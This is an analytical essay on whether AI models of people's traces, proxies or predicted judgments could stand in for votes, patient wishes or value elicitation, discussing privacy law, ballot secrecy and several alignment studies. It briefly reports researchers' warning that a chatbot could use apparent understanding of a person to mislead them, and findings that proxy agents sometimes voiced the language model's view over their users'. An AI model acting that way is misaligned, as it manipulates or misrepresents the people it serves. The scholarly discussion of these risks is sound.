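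People would still need to hold some real debates even if a model of considered judgments predicts what they would think afterwards, because someone has to check those predictions. Debates also bring out facts and compromises that weren't available beforehand. A farmer might mention that he could convert his barn in five years but not in two, and both sides might then agree on a later date. Lazar and Manuali accept that a virtual political arena for AI agents might achieve something similar, but say that building one would take much more than training good deputies.

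They also doubt that proxies would preserve the wisdom of crowds. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right about a factual question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all use proxies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. This objection is partly about accuracy, because proxies that perfectly imitated 101 different people would also reproduce their independent errors. But companies would probably build millions of proxies from a few models, and errors too rare to matter to any one owner could then shift many votes the same way.

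Voters can also remove a government that treats them badly. This works only if the government can't control what counts as their vote. A government that expected to lose could be tempted to adjust the model, and the change would be harder to detect than ballot stuffing.

Lechterman shows that the case for voting is still harder to make than many people assume. If democracy is valuable only because it tends to produce good laws, we would have a duty to hand power to an AI system that reliably produced better ones. If it is valuable because it prevents some people from ranking above others, rule by a machine might be acceptable, since the machine is nobody's neighbor or boss. He finds a stronger reason for human voting in people's need to see the laws they live under as their own work, because they would feel alienated under laws made entirely without them. He isn't sure how much weight to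 give this need, since many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Still, the problems of authorization and recounts don't depend on such an ideal, because they arise for anyone who has to live under a law and doesn't trust the people who run the model.

### Money and activity as votes

Each citizen has one vote in an election, but some people leave many more traces than others. If ten people give 100 likes each to posts about the egg ban and another 90 give five each, the ten account for 69% of the likes. Purchases have the further problem that they depend on money. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens are poor and 40 are well-off, and 60% of each group supports the ban, but only the well-off supporters can afford free-range eggs. An official who counts free-range purchases as support will find 24 supporters and miss the other 36, all of whom are poor.

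The official could allow each citizen one entry, however many likes or purchases she has. This removes the first kind of inequality but leaves the poor supporters on the wrong side. It also makes some entries less accurate than others. The model can use a person's own behavior if she has a long record, but for a neighbor who pays cash and avoids social media, it has to use the average of people who resemble him. His entry would count as much as Marta's, but it would mostly reflect what other people do. The digital twins in earlier tests were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

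Elections are unequal too, since some groups vote less. Lechterman adds that direct democracy, automated or not, may favor citizens with more education, free time or motivation. But a person who didn't vote in the last election can correct the imbalance by voting in the next, whereas someone who has left too few traces would have to shop more or spend more time online to correct it.

### Behavior that people know will count

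So far, Marta has bought eggs to eat them. If parliament announced that purchases would decide the ban, she would have a second reason to choose one box over another. She might buy free-range eggs until the count and then go back to the cheap ones. A company that opposed the ban could halve the price of caged eggs, and each additional sale would count as a vote for its side. Such a discount is ordinary business, although paying people for their ballots is a crime in most democracies.

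People might also avoid reading something if doing so could count against their own side. If Marta thought that opening an article by a cage manufacturer would count as sympathy for him, she would have a reason not to read his arguments. Her reading history would then be worse evidence of her opinion, and her opinion would rest on less information.

People already adjust what they post to their audience. Critics of predicting patients' wishes from social media object that many users show only the version of their lives that they want others to see. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that such users may be recognizable from how often and how personally they post. They add that patients may also try to impress their doctors in a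 planning interview. But anyone who knows that a pattern of posting counts as a sign of honesty can imitate it.

Strategic behavior can make a trace more informative. If everyone knew that upvoting a post against cages counted as support for the ban, nearly all the ban's supporters would upvote the post and few opponents would. The upvotes would then be better evidence of what people want from parliament, but they would effectively be votes, cast without secrecy or good protection against fake accounts.

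Officials could keep the model secret so that people wouldn't know which behavior counted. This would make the result harder to manipulate, but also harder to check. A secret model can't meet Lazar and Manuali's requirement that people be able to understand and contest a procedure for settling conflicts.

### The secret ballot

If a machine can predict Marta's vote for parliament, her landlord can use that prediction too. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that such predictions weaken one of the main protections of a secret vote, the protection against being shunned by neighbors or punished by employers and landlords for how one voted. In their example, a company wants to know how a woman named Mary voted in an American referendum on same-sex marriage. Public registers show whether she voted. Social media profiles supply her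 job, family, religion and interests. Her car is also a clue, because drivers of pickup trucks are more likely to vote Republican.

Mainz and colleagues think we can infer some people's past votes with near certainty. They mention a forecasting tool that gave a woman with a particular combination of race, beliefs, family and income a 97% chance of voting Democratic. Such a voter is unusually predictable. They also cite a model that predicted choices in the 2016 presidential election with 82.5% accuracy. Mary's vote on a single issue would often be harder to predict than her party.

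However, an employer or landlord can do harm with a much less accurate model. Suppose 1,000 people apply for apartments, half of them voted for the egg ban, and a landlord who hates the ban rejects everyone a model labels as a supporter. If the model is right about 82% of each group, he rejects 410 people who voted for the ban and 90 who didn't. Because the ballot was secret, those 90 can't prove how they voted.

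Mainz and colleagues don't think such inferences make it possible to buy votes, since even a very good prediction can't prove to the buyer that a particular voter kept her promise. A personal proxy could provide that proof. If Marta's phone kept a log of the votes it cast for her, a buyer could ask to see it before paying, and a husband or employer who had threatened her could demand to see it too. Deleting the log would protect her from them, but then she couldn't check whether the proxy had voted as she wanted.

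European law restricts such inferences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts political opinions in a special category of personal data, which organizations may process only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule requiring officials to declare their private interests online. The name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. By the same reasoning, an inferred score for Marta's politics should be protected even if she never stated an opinion. It is less clear whether her grocery receipts are sensitive before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

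A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, prohibits advertisers from targeting online political ads by profiling people with special-category data, including political opinions. Advertisers may use other personal data for this purpose only if they collected it from the person herself and have her explicit consent. These rules limit how a campaign may use a prediction, but they weren't written to address whether a proxy may cast a vote.

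The United States has no comparable general protection. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, explains that federal privacy laws generally don't regulate the sale of compiled personal data to government agencies. Agencies can therefore buy information that they would need a warrant to obtain directly. In a March 2026 letter published by the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general asked Congress to close this loophole. The coalition warned that such data reveal people's movements, associations and political activity, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance*.

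AI makes the loophole more important because it can search these records on a scale that human analysts can't. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* describes how talks between the Department of Defense and Anthropic collapsed after the company insisted on safeguards against using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. According to a newspaper report that Scott cites, the government wanted to be able to analyze commercial bulk data, such as location and web browsing records.

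### Patients who cannot speak

Medicine has a longer tradition of acting on what someone would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. In many countries, whoever decides for such a patient is supposed to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she were able.

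When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives' guesses about what a patient would want are only slightly better than chance, according to the research that Earp and colleagues cite. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to infer a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion.

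Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to add the patient's own records. They would adapt a language model to her emails, blog posts, medical decisions and answers to questionnaires, and possibly her likes, browsing and purchases. Developers could train the model for longer on medical records than on shopping data to give the medical records more influence. The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family to take part in the decision.

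Critics of the 2014 proposal objected that a decision about a patient should rest on her own values, not on what people of her age and religion usually want. The personal version at least partly answers this. It less clearly answers a second objection, that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a woman told her brother last month that she would refuse a feeding tube, he can report it without understanding why. That is a good reply when the machine has found such a statement. It is weaker when the machine has inferred her wishes from what she bought, because it is then guessing her answer rather than passing it on as her brother does.

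The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised a third objection, that patients may care how others find out what they want. A patient might accept a prediction based on her medical history but not one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance which data to include, or refuse the predictor altogether. This works only for people who choose while they still can. For everyone else, Earp and colleagues mention several options, including asking relatives for permission and using only public data, but don't settle which is right.

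The evidence on accuracy is still limited. In 2026, Earp and colleagues reported that other researchers had built a similar early predictor, using somewhat different methods, with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers considered this as good as or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. We would also need a baseline to judge how much of the predictor's accuracy comes from information about the individual. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, so researchers usually compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want in hypothetical situations. Those people might choose differently once they were ill.

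Even so, the case for the predictor is fairly strong, because the alternative is an anxious relative's guess, or no information at all if the patient has no relatives. Earp and colleagues mostly want doctors and families to use it alongside other evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects their version, which relies on personal records, and proposes a different AI tool.

The argument depends on the patient being unable to speak for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that doctors should follow the wishes of an adult who can make her own decisions, and use substituted judgment only when she can't. If the patient in Earp and colleagues' example woke up and refused the feeding tube, a prediction that she would accept it would no longer matter, however accurate the predictor had been for others. She might be one of the people it gets wrong, and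 even if it had been right about her earlier wishes, she is entitled to change her mind.

Marta can speak, so a prediction of her vote would replace an answer she could give herself. A country doesn't have to ask her hundreds of questions that she may be too busy to answer, and she can abstain on any she hasn't thought about. Doctors can't abstain, because continuing the treatment and stopping it are both decisions about the patient. The medical argument better supports another suggestion in the AI Frontiers article, that proxies might represent animals. The hens have a large stake in the ban and can't vote on it, but a proxy for them would have to rely on evidence about their welfare, since they never had political views to predict.

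## Using traces as evidence that people can correct

Marta, unlike an unconscious patient, can check a prediction of what she thinks. A machine could draft her view of the ban from her records, show her the draft, and let her confirm, change or reject it. This takes her less effort than writing out her view herself, and she can correct a wrong guess before anyone acts on it. But it helps only if she looks at the draft and her answer gets enough weight.

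### How much an answer should count

Suppose Marta's records suggest an 80% chance that she supports the ban. She reads about the cages and the prices, thinks it over, and says she opposes it. Her answer could still mislead the machine, because people misread questions or say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Suppose that 90% of opponents and 10% of supporters would say they oppose the ban in this situation. An opponent is then nine times as likely as a supporter to give Marta's answer.

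Out of 100 people with records like Marta's, 80 support the ban, and 8 of those 80 say no. The other 20 oppose it, and 18 of those 20 say no. Of the 26 people who say no, then, 8 support the ban, so Marta's answer lowers the chance that she supports it from 80% to 31%. Her records put the odds of support at 4 to 1, and her answer divides those odds by nine, to 4 to 9.

This calculation treats Marta's answer as one more piece of evidence, which her records can outweigh. If her records had indicated a 95% chance that she supported the ban, the same answer would have lowered it only to 68%. The machine would then still list her as a supporter after she had thought about the ban and rejected it.

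On another view, her answer settles the matter. This seems right for software that acts in her name, because her "no" is also an instruction. If a customer cancels a transfer, the bank may ask whether she meant to, but it can't send the money just because it is 68% sure she didn't mean to cancel. A pollster who only wants to estimate public opinion has better reason to use the 31%.

To measure the figure of nine, the pollster would need to know who really supports the ban, independently of what people say after reflection. But if he is looking for considered judgments, he has no better source than what people say after reflection. He can still catch slips by asking again in different words. If the second answer were as reliable as the first and the two answers' errors were independent, two "no"s would reduce the 80% to about 5%. But he shouldn't ask again only when an answer contradicts the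 records, because he would correct mistakes in one direction and leave the others in place.

### Showing people what a machine has inferred

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that uses a language model to turn ordinary traces, such as emails and screenshots, into statements about the user. Each statement comes with a level of confidence and the observations behind it. The system might infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user is invited, with full confidence, and that he needs to rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The user can edit or delete any statement and add new ones.

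In a test on recent emails, 18 people judged 76% of the statements about them accurate, and 100% of the statements with the highest confidence. A user could therefore save time by checking the statements with lower confidence first. But most of the published examples concern plans and work, which people can compare with facts they already know. If Marta has never thought about the ban, she can't check a statement about her view of it in the same way.

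In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people texted with a chatbot for a month, mostly about their daily lives. A language model then estimated how important each of 19 values was to them. The participants also saw a map of the topics they had discussed, linked to their messages. The model's estimates agreed moderately well with their answers to a standard questionnaire about the same values, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

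Participants objected when the model inferred too much from things they happened to say, or when it missed cultural nuance. But 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. People may therefore come to trust a machine's account of them despite its mistakes. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead them.

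### Surveys that train a feed

Platforms use corrections on a much larger scale, but give each user less control. Meta asks randomly selected Facebook users to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Few people rate any given video, so the company trained a small model to predict everyone else's ratings. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of engagement. Meta then moves videos up modestly if the model predicts that they match a user's interests, and moves the others down.

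Of the matches the new model identified, 63.2% were correct, up from 48.3% under the earlier rules. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common and low ones 6.84% less common. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

If Marta gets the question, she can rate one video, but she can't see or correct what the model has inferred about her interests. The "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons that Meta described in 2022 come closer to a correction. Meta noticed that some people liked a post and then asked to see less, and an algorithm trained only on likes would not have had that information.

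The company also has to choose what to ask. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth the user's time, and how likely the user was to return for more posts like it. The researchers, who work at Meta, favored the third because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had found survey models that tracked long-term retention, though not every survey did.

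Coming back is probably a better sign of value than watching for longer, as the two-system model of viewing suggests, but people also return out of habit. A company that selects questions by how well they predict retention will tend to drop those that measure what people think on reflection but don't predict retention. For example, Marta might answer thoughtfully when asked whether she wishes she had gone to bed earlier, and still open the app the next day.

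### Dialogues that draw out a standard

Other researchers ask people to explain their judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a person first comments on a few varied examples of a machine's behavior. A language model then lists features she may be relying on and others she might consider. She says which of them matter to her and why, and can revise her earlier comments if her view has changed. Next, she comments on the example for which the model's prediction of her judgment is least certain. If the model gives one example a 90% chance of being acceptable to her and another 55%, she comments on the second. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to evaluate behavior she hasn't seen.

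In the first of two studies, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully while picking apples near other workers' orchards. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an emergency. After the dialogue, everyone labeled 50 new cases, some of which the researchers used to test the models.

| What the model learned from | Respectful behavior | Car dilemmas |
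|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respectful behavior give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so random guessing would score 50%. The dialogue beat all the alternatives there, probably because participants meant different things by respect. One cared only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven criteria. The participants agreed more about the car, and a small neural network trained on their labels easily beat the dialogue. The dialogue used GPT-3.5, which was already old, so a current language model would probably do better.

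It is harder to say what the dialogue measured, because participants labeled the test cases afterward, and several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. The model may have scored well partly because it had influenced the views it was predicting. That isn't necessarily bad, since a good question from a friend can have the same effect, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model's questions were helpful or leading.

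### The moral graph

The method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* combines many people's values into a standard for a chatbot. Each participant picks a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants advice. A chatbot interviews him about what he would pay attention to in answering. If he replies with a slogan, it asks about choices he has made or people he admires. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what he would pay attention to, which he can edit until he is satisfied.

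Participants next read stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most say yes, the second value ranks above the first in that situation. These rankings form a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing to the wiser ones. The researchers find the best-supported values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. It also counts indirect support, so if people rank A above B and C above A, the support for A also counts toward C.

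In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Women who had had or considered an abortion mentioned one value most often, and it rose in the ranking as more participants voted, although nobody had given these women extra votes. That rise is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and participants' approval doesn't show that the cards were accurate. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A harder test would give half the participants a story about the opposite change.

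The moral graph is also a poor fit for the egg ban. An interviewer could start from Marta's upvote and ask what she had in mind, and her card might mention whether an animal can move freely and whether a poor family can eat well. But two people could accept that card and vote differently. The method is designed to find the more personal values behind political positions, while parliament needs to know the positions themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some conflicts have winners and losers and no value that reconciles the two sides, and they suggest settling those another way, such as by voting.

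### Representatives that people rarely correct

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested on a public website whether people will correct an AI agent that speaks for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps written notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own and write an opinion from these notes, or the user can ask for an interview on the topic first. Agents propose joint statements and rank them, and a voting rule selects a winner. Users can change the notes, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent wrote, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email points each user to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

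Only eight of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted ever used these controls to revise an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at the opinions, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence that the agents represented them well.

There are signs that the agents often didn't express their users' views. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's view was replacing the users', though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions aren't always wrong. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

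When a user does edit an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented her or she has changed her mind. If the agent was wrong about Marta from the start, someone should correct its earlier contributions too, but if a farmer persuaded her last week, those contributions were accurate when the agent wrote them. The site currently leaves earlier contributions unchanged in both cases. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened.

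Two language models judged the winning statements more representative than statements produced in nine other ways, but rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly everyone could endorse a statement that hens deserve decent lives and food should be affordable, but parliament would still not know whether to pass the ban.

### Changing what the machine aims at

All these methods try to give a machine a better picture of what people want or value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be the target at all. They think an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. People's stated preferences are then information for working out good standards.

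They accept that a machine can learn a score for each option in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Software that orders Marta's eggs could therefore learn from her receipts. A general assistant would need broader standards. It should admit when it doesn't know what she wants, avoid carrying her preferences from one setting into another, help her with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and respect other people's interests. An assistant that inferred her political opinions from her egg purchases would be doing its job badly by these standards, even if it guessed right.

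Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can agree on such rules more easily than on how to rank every outcome. If they can't agree, they can use separate systems, as long as this doesn't burden anyone else. Designers could also use rules that people *would* agree to if they negotiated. This would save a lot of time, but the objection to predicted votes applies here too, because nobody has consented to a predicted agreement.

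In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to change how machines represent values. They object that a list of preferences treats an addiction like a deeply held value and leaves out people's reasons. They also think written principles leave too much open, such as one from an earlier public consultation that said an AI should be fun. They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value without deciding which values are right. A model might admit only criteria that a person sees as part of living well, tie norms to what a community practices, or require that a new value correct an error in an old one. If a user says she wants to be healthy, an assistant might find out that she means having energy and enjoying exercise, rather than living as long as possible.

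The group includes all three developers of the moral graph and presents it as an early example. They want such models to guide companies and regulators too, so that people's wish for friendship doesn't get turned into a target number of daily users. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Somebody also has to apply the rules. If Marta says cheap food matters to her, a model might discard this as only a means to something else. She might reply that feeding her children well on a small income is part of being a good parent. She needs to be able to overrule the model, or its designers will have decided which of her reasons count.

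### Who gets to negotiate

People can accept the same standard and disagree about what it requires. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. Some of those who wanted truthfulness meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and some that it should report unpopular views. These people could all agree that an AI must be truthful but disagree about what it should tell Marta about the ban.

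The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, so their answers are first thoughts from a selected group. Negotiations would also draw a selected group, because people with free time and an interest in the subject are more likely to take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an AI system could harm most, who often know more about the harm. For the egg ban, these people might be farmers who could lose their businesses or families who struggle to pay for food, and the two sides would probably disagree about who has more at stake.

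### Anchoring, effort and cost

When a machine shows its guess first, people may accept it because it is already there. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell which views a user would have reported on her own and which she accepted when a model suggested them.

Suppose Marta's screen says "You support the ban" and asks her to confirm. If 99% of supporters and 60% of opponents would confirm this, her agreement raises the chance that she supports the ban only from the earlier 80% to 87%. A rejection would lower it to 9%, because few supporters would reject a correct guess. Out of 100 people like her, about 91 would confirm the guess, so the company could advertise 91% approval for guesses that are right 80% of the time. To avoid this, the machine could ask for her view before showing its guess, but she would then lose much of the convenience of a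 draft.

Checking drafts also takes time. Marta would need ten hours a year to spend two minutes on each of 300 bills, and 75 hours for a fifteen-minute interview about each. The moral graph took participants a median of 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per person. For ten million people, that would be 350 billion tokens and about 2.5 million hours of participants' time. Cheaper computing would reduce the cost of the tokens but not the time participants spend. Blair and colleagues add that consulting a language model about every action while training another system can take too much computation. The language model could instead write a short scoring program, which would need less computation to run but be less flexible.

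A machine could save people time by asking only those whose records leave it uncertain, but it would miss the errors it makes when confident. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that each of 1,000 people supports the ban, and 950 of them do. It would never ask the other 50, who most need to correct it. Asking a random few of the 1,000 would show roughly how many such errors there are, but any of the 50 who weren't asked would still have to find their own entries and object.
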